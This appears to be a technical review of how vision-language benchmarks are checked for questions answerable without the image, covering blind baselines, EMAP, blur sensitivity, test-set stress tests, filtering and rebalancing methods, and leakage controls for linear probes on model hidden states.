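The models' answers to the deleted questions indicate that they can interpret microscope images much better than these scores alone suggest. With images, Gemini-3-Pro answered about 717 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly. Only about 56 of these were among the questions that were kept, which leaves 661 among the 802 that were deleted. It had answered 335 of the deleted questions correctly without images, so at least 326 of the other 467, or 70%, were questions it got wrong without images and right with them. The models' output was partly random, so some answers would have changed on any second attempt, but hardly that many.

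B-Clean thus deleted hundreds of questions on which the image seems to have helped. The questions it kept probably include many that are very hard or have a wrong answer key, as some of those that Yuan and colleagues audited did.

After filtering, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on both MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that non-visual answers had distorted the original rankings. But the two models' filtered scores differ by about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so a rerun could easily reverse their order. Asadi and colleagues also report no control in which they deleted the same number of questions at random, which would show how far rankings move just because fewer questions remain.

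They do warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering. Such a model has an advantage because the filtering didn't remove the questions it would have got right by luck.

A stricter definition of a blind success would keep more good questions in the benchmark. *VideoKR* (2026), which filters video questions with three models, counts a question as solvable only if a model answers it correctly in all three trials. If each trial is a fresh guess among four options, a guesser passes with probability 1/64, and three guessers together would remove under 5% of the questions. Repetition does not help if a model makes the same arbitrary choice every time, so the order of the options should change between trials. Reordering still does not help if a model always prefers the content of one option.

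### What a blind score proves

As the work on SNLI showed, a high blind score does not prove that a model ignores the rest of its input. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) gives another example. Its benchmark shows a model a picture with either a sarcastic caption or a caption that belongs to a different picture, and asks whether the caption is sarcastic. The sarcastic captions come from social media and the others from a language model. A classifier trained on the captions alone was right 99.6% of the time. The best of four vision-language models, which saw the pictures but had no training on the benchmark, reached only 74.2%, so it cannot have fully used the cues in the captions. It may still have used some of them, since adding hashtags and similar markers to captions changed the models' answers.

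An evaluator can test whether a model follows the text by changing the rest of the item so that the text points to the wrong answer. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* did this with 600 pairs of sentences, rewriting the context so that a different answer became right and leaving the other sentence unchanged. The full model gave the new answer in 75 to 90% of cases for most kinds of change, but in only 42% when the other sentence changed from possibly true to following from the context.

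The equivalent for images is to keep the question and options but find a second picture that makes a different option correct. This takes about as much work as building a paired benchmark, but a few hundred items can be enough for a check.

A low blind score does not guarantee clean data either, as the code words hidden in SNLI showed. In a simpler case, Feng and colleagues copied every item three times, once for each possible answer, and replaced each copy's context sentence with its answer. A model that saw only the other sentence could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding anything. In an image benchmark, a watermark that varied with the right answer would have the same effect. It would show up in the no-question condition but not in the no-image condition.

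SugarCrepe showed that when filtering gives a benchmark a low blind score, the score may not stay low for other models. Feng and colleagues cite a similar case, the text benchmark SWAG. Its designers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input classifiers, but BERT, a stronger model given the full input, then solved the benchmark easily.

### Removing only the interaction between image and text

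Even if a model needs both inputs, it may not relate them to each other. It could take one hint from the image and another from the text and add them up. Hessel and Lee (2020) developed a test for this, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*

Let f(t, v) be the scores a model gives to the possible answers for text t and image v. EMAP runs the model on every text with every image in a set of N items, including all the mismatched pairs, and replaces its scores for item i by

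f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ).

The replacement score for each pair is the text's average score over all images plus the image's average score over all texts, minus the overall average, which would otherwise count twice. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the last term, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it.) Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text part and an image part has a lower squared error against the original scores over all the pairs. If accuracy stays the same after the replacement, the model's success did not depend on relating the two inputs.

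In the mug example from Winoground, the first caption averages 0.27 over the two photographs, the first photograph averages 0.29 over the two captions, and the overall average is 0.2675. EMAP therefore changes the score of the correct match from 0.30 to 0.27 + 0.29 − 0.2675 = 0.2925. The difference of 0.0075 is a quarter of the gap between the right pairing's total (0.55) and the wrong one's (0.52). So for two images and two captions, EMAP removes exactly what GroupMatch tests for.

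Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on artificial data whose labels depended on how text and image features combined. With EMAP applied, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, two question-answering datasets that their designers had balanced to require both inputs, so the model must have related questions to images. But the reduced scores were still well above the 23.4% and 18.1% that always giving the most common answer would have scored, so a good part of LXMERT's accuracy came from the inputs taken separately.

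By contrast, the best model lost almost nothing on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, which had not been balanced in this way. In one task, judging the sentiment of tweets, a model that could relate text and image scored 80.9% and a purely additive one scored 76.1%. The better model still scored 80.7% after the projection, so little of its lead came from relating text and image.

Both inputs may still matter when EMAP leaves the score unchanged. A sum of separate text and image scores can express a rule such as "yes only if the text mentions a dog and the picture shows one" if the threshold is high enough, although it cannot express "yes if exactly one of them has a dog". An EMAP result also applies only to a particular model on a particular dataset, so the task may require an interaction that the model failed to learn.

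The method pairs every image with every question, so a set of 500 items takes 250,000 runs. The answers must also mean the same thing throughout, as "yes" and "no" do. In ordinary multiple-choice items, option A is a different answer each time, so an image's average score for "A" over all questions is meaningless.

### Blurring the part that matters

A model that needs the image may still pay no attention to the part the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested this by blurring that part. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", a program extracts the word "spoon", an object detector draws a box around the best match, and another model traces the object's outline within the box. The program then blurs the traced region heavily and compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, p and q:

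VSI = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

The sum runs over possible tokens y, and zero means nothing changed. Zhang counts a model as insensitive on an item if this visual sensitivity index is below 0.05.

Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97% of items fell below this threshold. The index measures probabilities, so these figures are not the shares of answers that stayed the same. Zhang counted changed answers on 83 images chosen because Qwen3-VL-8B had shown low sensitivity for them, and the six models' preferred token changed on 2 to 11% of these images. Given how the images were chosen, low rates were likely, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B, and they do not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

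The models do use images in general. When Zhang blurred the entire picture, the share of insensitive items for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from about 42% to 6%. A linear probe on each model's vision encoder also distinguished blurred from clean pictures with 72 to 79% accuracy on the 83 images. Zhang concludes that the encoder encodes the change but the language model often doesn't use that information.

Several other explanations could account for part of the result:

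- The blur may miss the evidence. POPE, one of the benchmarks, asks whether an object is in the picture, and often it is not. The detector still found a region for over 97% of POPE and MMVP questions, so for absent objects it must often have marked something else. Blurring that should leave the answer at "no".
- The blur may leave enough evidence behind. A blurred spoon beside a bowl of soup is still easy to guess from its outline and surroundings.
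- Very confident models can change a good deal without crossing the threshold. If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 93%, the index is only 0.04, although "no" has become seven times as likely.
- Some outputs were broken. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a meaningless token on 333 of 500 POPE items, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang left these out when computing accuracy but kept them when measuring sensitivity. A model about to produce the same nonsense either way will look insensitive.

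The result is inconclusive because the probe may be detecting blur rather than a spoon. A more convincing test would also blur an equally large region elsewhere in the picture and keep only the items that people can no longer answer when the relevant region is blurred.

Low sensitivity is not a reliable sign of error either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of items wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests fine visual details, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth.

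### Video and sound

A video question is too easy if a model can answer it from the text alone or from a single frame. *VideoKR* gave models the question, the options and one randomly chosen frame. On two benchmarks of expert knowledge, MMVU and Video-MMMU, leading models still answered more than 35% of the questions correctly. The researchers applied the three-trial filter to these two benchmarks and a third, SciVideoBench, and kept 1,254 questions. They also had experts write 746 new questions for videos whose original questions had failed.

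A single-frame score includes questions the model could have answered without any frame, so it should be compared with a blind score. If a model scores 35% with no frames, 40% with one and 60% with all of them, the single frame adds five points and the rest of the video adds twenty. Shuffling the frames then shows how much of that twenty-point gain depends on the order of events. Some of it may not, because questions such as "How many different people appear?" require many frames but can be answered with the frames in any order.

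The full-video score can be misleading if the model is given too few frames. In an hour-long film, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost two minutes apart and may all miss the relevant scene. The model then scores near chance with the "full" video, so a single frame appears to do just as well. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, takes its reference scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames, but uses 128 on long-video benchmarks where the 32-frame score is close to chance.

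*Video-Index* excludes benchmarks that require sound. For those, the evaluator can replace the soundtrack with silence of the same length, but also has to remove any subtitles, or the model can read what it was supposed to hear. A soundtrack from another video serves the same purpose as a wrong image. Testing the model with the sound but not the picture also helps, because a narrator may say what the question asks the model to see.

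## Training a text-only model on the test set and removing what it solves

A blind test that prompts an existing model misses patterns that appear only across many questions, such as a number that is usually the right answer. FOIL had such a pattern, and a classifier trained on its captions exploited it. FOIL came with a training set, but most current benchmarks have only test questions.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore train a model on the test questions themselves. Their Test-set Stress-Test, as they revised it in 2026, has five steps:

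1. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model on the questions, options and right answers of four folds. Brown and colleagues use Qwen2-7B, a 2024 language model, and train only a small set of added weights.
3. Have the trained model answer the fifth fold and record a score s(x) for each question x. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it is partial credit that depends on how close the answer is.
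4. Repeat from the untrained model with a different fold held out, until every question has a score.
5. Compare the average with the score of the same model without any training.

The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions. It is a check for designers to run before releasing a benchmark, and the trained model has no other use.

### Knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts

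Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A knowledge-based shortcut uses facts from pretraining, as when a model estimates the height of a refrigerator it cannot see. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the benchmark's questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, which asks about counts, sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench asks similar questions about photographs. When it asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are closer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never closer in the 42 questions that include one.

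Training on four folds teaches a model these regularities but adds little to its general knowledge, so the gain in accuracy comes mainly from statistical shortcuts. The table gives percentage scores without images. The last column shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, a much stronger 2024 model that had no such training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o |
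|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

Without training on the test set, a model prompted with only the text of the questions scores close to the 25% expected from guessing on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. General knowledge helps little with either, because MMStar excludes questions that text-only models could answer and VSI-Bench asks about particular rooms that no model has read about. Training on four folds of the test set and testing on the fifth raises the score more on VSI-Bench, because its questions repeat the same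 templates and household objects. MMStar's questions have less in common because they come from six different benchmarks.

MMMU is the opposite case. GPT-4o answered more than half of its multiple-choice questions without the images, but Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other folds. Blind success on MMMU therefore seems to come from knowledge, some of which may be memory of MMMU itself. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMStar, reports that the vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above its underlying language model, and takes this as a sign that MMMU questions had leaked into the multimodal training data. But the language model's own score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, so about half of the difference may come from answer format.

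The near-zero gain on MMMU is less reliable than the large gain on VSI-Bench. It rises to 5.4 points when measured by accuracy instead of probability. The model also trained on only about 680 MMMU questions in each round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. Benchmark size cannot fully explain the difference in gains, because CV-Bench and Video-MME have about the same number of questions but very different gains. Still, repeating the run on a subset of 850 VSI-Bench questions would make the comparison with MMMU fairer.

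To find out which cues matter, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on hand-made features of the questions. On VSI-Bench's questions about the size of an object, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only the most frequent answers. Nearly all of its success came from one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the other folds. A model can estimate a dishwasher's size well without the video, because dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, but it needs the video for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

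Hand-made features can leak the answer. For example, computing how often a question's correct answer is also correct for other questions requires knowing the correct answer. To detect such leaks, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels of the held-out fold and checking that none of the fold's features change.

### Tested models do not see the answers

One objection is that a model under evaluation never gets the answers to four fifths of the test, so the test's designer might reasonably ignore patterns that can be learned only from those answers.

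But other people can learn them if they train on data from the same source. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about rooms outside the benchmark, then fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on the questions and their videos. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%. Without the videos, it rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9% to 44.7%. A reader who saw only the 20.4-point gain would conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning, although it could have gained nearly as much without the videos.

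The problem also occurs outside this experiment. Cambrian-S, a video model for spatial reasoning, scored 46.9% on VSI-Bench without the videos, while five models that Brown and colleagues tested without any such fine-tuning scored between 25.9% and 32.5%. The objection still partly applies to general-purpose models like these five, which do not seem to have learned VSI-Bench's patterns, so each model still needs its own blind test.

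Random folds somewhat exaggerate how much of the benchmark a text-only model can solve. Several questions concern the same room, so a model may learn about a room from four folds and then be tested on that room in the fifth. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, but Qwen2-7B's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Designers should report results for both random folds and folds grouped by room.

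### Removing the predictable questions

The scores s(x) can also be used to choose which questions to remove. Brown and colleagues adapted a filter called AFLite, which was first used to build the commonsense test *WinoGrande* (2019). *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies the filter in more detail. AFLite uses a language model's vector for each item. It trains linear classifiers on many random subsets of the data, and each classifier predicts the labels of the items it was not trained on. An item's predictability is the share of these predictions that are correct. AFLite deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process on the rest until no item's predictability exceeds a set threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

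Le Bras and colleagues applied this to SNLI, the text-only dataset with telltale words like "nobody". Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% for RoBERTa, a language model trained on the data. It was 88.3% on a random subset of the same size, so the smaller training set accounts for only a few points. Deleting the same number of items in one pass with one model lowered accuracy to 72.1%.

Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed items that were simply easy. Their classifiers used both sentences of an item, so an item could be predictable because its meaning was clear. A blind model avoids part of this problem because it cannot use the image to solve an item.

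A small example shows why the filter works in rounds. Suppose that of 100 counting questions, 53 have the answer "2", 25 have "3" and 22 have other answers. A blind model always answers "2". Deleting all 53 questions it gets right leaves 47, of which 25, again 53%, have the answer "3". Deleting a few questions at a time and retraining the blind model after each round would stop the deletion of "2" questions after 28, when "2" and "3" are equally common.

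Brown and colleagues call their version iterative bias pruning. They judge it by the vision-blind gap and compare every result with removing the same number of questions at random. Without this control, a change in the gap might come from a smaller or different sample. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench.

| What they removed | Questions left | Gap | Gap after random removal |
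|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,130 | 12.4 | |
| Questions chosen by hand-written rules | 2,362 | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Automatic choice, same share of every question type | 2,360 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Automatic choice, same number per type as the hand-written rules | 2,362 | 14.5–14.7 | 12.4 |
| Automatic choice, only 1,000 questions | 4,130 | 12.4 | 12.2 |

The hand-written rules worked best. They use statistics of the answers to delete 54% of the questions, for example when an object's size is close to the average for its kind. Blind accuracy fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and accuracy with the videos fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The automatic filter did about half as well when it removed the same share of questions, and deleting 1,000 questions with it had almost no effect.

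The hand-filtered set still has shortcuts. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 generated questions raises the blind score by 11.7 points on the filtered set, compared with 18.8 on the original. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the filtered set, so it may also contain new patterns. For instance, a model trained on a set without typical sizes may learn to avoid the typical answer.

The gap widened markedly for only two of the seven models, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B and Cambrian-S (from 19.2 to 26.0), which had the highest initial blind scores. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had one of the lowest, the gap went from 9.0 to 8.5. One would expect this if the filter removes a shortcut that most of the models had not learned.

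On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to learn, Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions with the largest gains from training. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. This fits their account, but it is weak evidence about MMMU because, as they point out, the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench, where the filtering was successful.

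### What removal costs

Many of the deleted questions were still useful. The figures for the full and filtered sets imply that the fine-tuned model scored about 64% with the videos and 56% without them on the 2,768 questions that hand-written rules removed. The videos added almost nine points on these questions, about half as much as on the questions that remained. Filtering also left fewer than half the questions, which makes the sampling error about 1.5 times as large.

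The rules also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the easy share of relative-direction questions rose from 22% to 55%. This change does not explain the wider gap, because random removal with the same number of questions per type left the gap at 12.4. But scores on the two versions are not comparable, and Brown and colleagues released the filtered set under its own name, VSI-Bench-Debiased.

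Other researchers now use it that way. *SpatialDuet* (2026) re-scored existing answers on part of the filtered set and found a lead over Cambrian-S-3B similar to the 6.9-point lead on the ordinary questions. The shortcuts that the rules removed therefore probably do not explain the lead. *ReTAC* (2026) averages scores on the easy, medium and hard direction questions separately before combining them, so the change in their proportions does not affect the combined score, though the medium score rests on only 54 questions.

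Filters that keep what models get wrong also concentrate labelling errors. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026), described below, collected 837 yes/no picture questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label. Another AI model, not among the 30, judged 722 of these labels (86%) wrong, compared with six of 218 (3%) for randomly chosen questions. A person who checked a sample confirmed most of the errors.

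### The share of misleading questions can decide the winner

Removing questions where a cue points to the right answer raises the share where it points to a wrong one. Suppose a cue is right on 60 of 100 questions, wrong on 10 and absent from 30. If a filter removes 50 of the 60, the cue is wrong on 10 of the remaining 50 questions, so the share rises from 10% to 20%. This can change which model ranks first.

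CueDial, a benchmark that Mohammad and Younis released in October 2026, varies this share deliberately. Its questions ask whether an object is in a picture. A question misleads if the scene suggests an object that is missing, such as a mouse beside a keyboard and a monitor, or if text in the picture contradicts what it shows. For each kind of cue, there are three pools of questions: misleading ones (C), neutral ones with the same right answer (N), and ones with the opposite answer and no misleading cue (O). Half of every test set comes from O. A share d of the whole set, between 0 and one half, comes from C and the rest from N, so "yes" and "no" are always equally common. If e is a model's error rate on a pool, its expected error on the test set is

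½e(O) + ½e(N) + d[e(C) − e(N)].

This is a straight line in d, and the lines of two models can cross at most once. Suppose model A gets 4% of the O and N questions wrong and 44% of the misleading ones, while model B gets 10% and 20% wrong. With no misleading questions, A has the lower error rate, 4% against 10%. At d = 0.2, both models get 12% wrong. At d = 0.5, B has the lower error rate, 15% against 24%. Both rankings are correct for their share of misleading questions, but a benchmark with a single fixed share can show only one of them.

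In two sets of CueDial questions, text pasted into the picture denied that a visible object was there. The model with the lowest error rate on ordinary questions had an error rate up to 17 percentage points higher than the best model's on one of these sets, and up to 26 points higher on the other. Mohammad and Younis found similar reversals outside CueDial. On 32 test sets about random objects, InternVL3-14B's error rate was about three points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. But it was 12 to 13 points higher on test sets from two other image collections, where 80% of the questions asked about objects that the scene suggested but that were missing.

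However, the share of misleading questions does not determine the ranking by itself. On photographs from MS-COCO, the two models tied even when 80% of the questions were misleading, probably because the cue rarely misled any of the 21 models in the comparison, which all answered about 70% of those questions correctly.

Filtering may also leave the ranking of a broad set of models nearly unchanged. When Yuan and colleagues cut their pool of 23,250 items to 7,262, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the top three kept their places and the overall order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means no change). These models differed widely in ability. Filtering is more likely to change the order of two models that have similar overall scores but rely on different cues.

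### How MMStar and MMMU-Pro choose what to keep

Two widely used benchmarks, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, were filtered by prompting text-only models, without training them on the test set. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a much higher threshold for deleting a question than MMStar does.

| | MMStar | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 22,401 questions from six benchmarks | MMMU |
| Text-only models | Eight, one answer each | Four, ten answers each |
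| Deletes a question if | At least three models get it right | At least three models get it right more than five times out of ten |
| Sound four-option questions lost through guessing | 32% | 0–5% |
| Next steps | Experts choose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 | Draw 1,800, add options, remove 70 more |

The figures in the row on guessing are for models that guess independently of each other. MMMU-Pro's figure is close to zero if each model makes a new guess every time, and 5% if each model repeats its first guess.

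MMStar could absorb the loss of questions because it started with far more than it needed. Its strict rule also left little for text-only models to use. None of the 22 tested scored above 26.4%, where chance was 24.6%. Some of these models had been used for the filtering, but the highest-scoring one had not.

MMMU-Pro's lenient rule keeps questions that two of the four models answer reliably, so Yue and colleagues also made the remaining questions harder to guess. GPT-4o and human reviewers raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. With images, GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions and 54.0% on those questions with the extra options. Much of the second drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, and the usual correction for guessing reduces it from 10.7 to about 6 points.

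A third version of MMMU-Pro puts the whole question into a screenshot. This tests whether models can read the question from an image, but it doesn't remove text shortcuts, since a model that has read the question can use the same clues.

Neither rule stops later models from answering the retained questions from text alone. In the blind tests of late-2025 models, three still answered nearly half of MMMU-Pro's four-option questions correctly. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark about videos that present data, shows the same limit with newer models. A text-only screen deleted 75.5% of its 28,897 candidate questions. Without the video, five other models then scored 23 to 32 points higher on the deleted questions than on the retained ones, so the screen's results carried over to other models. But those five still answered 36 to 56% of the retained questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

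As with B-Clean, a model that helps to choose the questions is at a disadvantage on them. Suppose four models vote, and a question is removed if at least two answer it correctly. When exactly one of the first three is right, the question is removed if the fourth is also right, but stays and counts against the fourth if it is wrong. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model scores no higher on the questions kept when it votes than on those kept when an outside model votes in its place, provided that its scored answers are the same ones used in the vote.

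Filtering can also lower the ranking of models related to the voting models. In text-only experiments, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that most models fell several places when the filter used a model with the same pretrained base. It is therefore best to filter with models from several families and leave those models out of the final ranking. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) compares filters for questions about traffic videos and measures their effect with a model that none of the filters used.

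### Rewriting and rebalancing

A designer can add questions with other answers instead of deleting questions with the answer "2". Lowering the share of counting questions with the answer "2" from 53% to 25% requires deleting 37 questions or writing 112 new ones for every 100 in the original set. Deleting takes less work, but it cannot add cases that the benchmark lacks.

*ReVSI* (2026) rebuilds VSI-Bench this way. The original left out objects that occur only once in a scene, because counting them seemed too easy. This made "2" the smallest possible answer and helped create a shortcut, since always answering "2" scores 62% on the counting questions. *ReVSI* brings single objects back and adds questions that ask for the total of two kinds of object. It also drops objects of nearly fixed size, such as toilets and beds, and looks for unusual examples of others, such as refrigerators.

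Rebuilding a benchmark can also correct wrong answers, which a blind filter cannot detect. *ReVSI* redrew the outlines of objects and rooms by hand in 381 scenes, because the original answers came from flawed 3D scans that missed visible objects and distorted sizes. It also provides separate versions for models that see 16, 32 or 64 frames, so that each question can be answered from the frames the model gets.

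Models fine-tuned on spatial data gain much less on *ReVSI* than on VSI-Bench. Shortcuts in the old questions are a likely reason, but *ReVSI* also changed the labels, scenes and templates, so rebalancing may not explain the whole difference. In a more direct test, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, which made the right answer zero. Fine-tuned models often reported objects that were no longer in the video.

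For a benchmark that a program generates from templates, rebalancing is usually the better choice, since new questions take little work to produce once the annotations are correct. Exam questions like MMMU's take a lot of work to write, and text-only models that solve them rely mostly on knowledge, so changing how often each answer occurs won't stop them. The designer has to rewrite these questions so that the image supplies a necessary fact. The MMStar paper gives the example of replacing "What is the capital of Nebraska?" with a question about the capital of the area highlighted on a map.

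## Building the training and test data for a probe on hidden states

Removing or rewriting leaky questions protects a test that the model answers itself. A trained probe needs further checks, because it will use anything in its training images that predicts the label. *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late* (Yoshida, Kudo et al., 2026) describes a clear case of this problem and a fix.

### A probe that read the colour without finding the node

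One study used linear probes to find where a vision-language model encodes the parts of a diagram, such as the colour of node A or the direction of the arrow between A and B. Its main model was Qwen3-VL-8B. It generated diagrams with five lettered nodes and varied 11 properties. For each property and each layer of the vision encoder, it trained one probe on the hidden states of all image patches. It then tested the probe at each patch position separately, on diagrams in which every node stayed in the same place. The results map where in the picture the probe works.

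In pilot runs, the probe for node A's colour scored 100% on some patches without finding node A. It simply reported the colour of the patch. A short calculation shows how training can encourage this. Suppose a patch lies on a red node, the nodes' colours are independent, and all eight colours are equally common. One node in five is A, and then the label is "red". In the other four cases, the label is the colour of a different node, which is red one time in eight. The probability that the label is "red" is therefore

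1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 30%,

compared with 10% for each other colour. The best guess is the local colour, even though it is usually wrong during training. In the test diagrams, however, node A never moves, so on the patches it covers the local colour is always the right answer. By scoring each position separately, the researchers had in effect found node A for the probe.

Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding an equal number of training diagrams without the target, node A, all given a new label, "not present". If the probe detects a red patch but not which node it belongs to, the correct label is "not present" in 50% of cases and "red" in only 15%, so it does best by predicting "not present". That prediction is always wrong on the test set, because every test diagram contains the target. To score well, the probe has to detect both the colour and the node.

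The layouts also help rule out the possibility that the probe merely learned one region of the picture. In training, the nodes have random positions, so no region is typical of node A. In testing, the layout is fixed but new to the probe, and the researchers repeated the test with several layouts. When they moved node A from the bottom right to the left side, the accurate patches moved with it.

The paper reports that the repair removed the shortcut. But every test diagram contains the target node, so the tests cannot measure how often the probe predicts a colour for a node that isn't there. A designer who copies this method should add diagrams without the target.

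### What the repaired probes found

The table gives the accuracy of the model's own answers in per cent. The last column gives the same model's accuracy after the researchers trained its language model on 4,900 similar diagrams without changing the vision encoder.

| Property | Chance | Original model | After training the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
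| Shape of node A | 20.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 |
| Arrows into node A | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 |
| Arrows out of node A | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 |
| Colour of edge AB | 12.5 | 80.6 | 90.6 |
| Style of edge AB (solid or dashed) | 50.0 | 85.7 | 91.1 |
| Existence of edge AB | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| Direction of edge AB | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| Two-step path from A to B | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
| Number of nodes labelled A | 20.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
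| Number of edges | 20.0 | 83.8 | 88.3 |

The original model was close to chance on the direction of an arrow (53.9%) and on paths through an intermediate node (55.9%). Unclear wording may explain part of the first result, because the options were "forward" and "backward" and the question did not define which way was forward. The scoring rule may also have raised some results, because it accepts any answer that contains the correct label. The labels for existence are "exist" and "not exist", so the rule, taken literally, accepts "not exist" whichever label is correct.

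The probes read node properties from patches on or near the node, and read them better in later encoder layers. They could read the two counts from almost anywhere in the picture, including the white background. Edge properties were hard to read from any single patch. Most became readable only in the language model, at the words in the question that name the nodes, and paths remained hard to read even there. The paper is not quite consistent about edge direction, because according to the abstract, edge information becomes linearly readable in the text tokens, but an appendix lists direction among the properties that linear probes capture poorly.

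Training the language model raised accuracy on edge direction from 53.9% to 70.8%, although the encoder had not changed. The encoder's output must therefore contain information about direction that the probes barely detected. This information may be spread over several patches, so a probe on one patch would miss it.

Even with the "not present" label, a probe may detect a simpler property than the one it is meant to test. A diagram with five edges usually has a larger coloured area than a diagram with one, so a probe for the number of edges could respond to the coloured area instead. Varying the length and thickness of the lines independently of their number would separate edge count from coloured area.

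### What the interventions found

To test whether the model uses the information the probes decode, Yoshida and colleagues selected every patch where a probe beat chance. They replaced the hidden states of these patches with an average over all images and positions, then measured the model's accuracy. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen patches.

In a late layer of the vision encoder, replacing the selected patches lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than the control did for node shape, 32.9 for edge colour and 17.5 for arrows into the node. For the number of edges, the probe beat chance on every patch in most layers, which made the two conditions identical. The researchers therefore replaced only the half of the patches on which the probe did better, and accuracy fell 15 to 22 points further than in the control at every layer tested except the last layer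 of the language model. In all four models, the intervention lowered accuracy for node colour, node shape and edge colour.

It made little difference for edge direction and paths, which is uninformative because the answers were already near chance. The paper gives the same explanation for edge existence, but the main model had answered 81.2% of those questions correctly, so its accuracy had plenty of room to fall. The extra loss was never more than 2.5 points. Perhaps the probe had selected patches that the model does not rely on for this question.

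The large drops have more than one explanation. The accurate patches for node shape lie on node A, while random patches fall mostly elsewhere. Replacing the patches on node A removes both its shape and its letter, which the model needs to identify the node in the question. The result shows that the model's answers depend on these patches. Showing that they depend on the information the probe decoded would require removing only that information, as amnesic probing does.

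### Choosing the best of many patches

Yoshida and colleagues score each layer by taking the accuracy of the best patch in each test layout and averaging over the layouts. They count a property as readable if an accuracy exceeds plain chance. This rule favours weak signals, because the best of many guesses usually beats chance.

A two-way property has 200 test diagrams per layout. If a probe guesses, its accuracy on one patch has a standard deviation of

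√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points.

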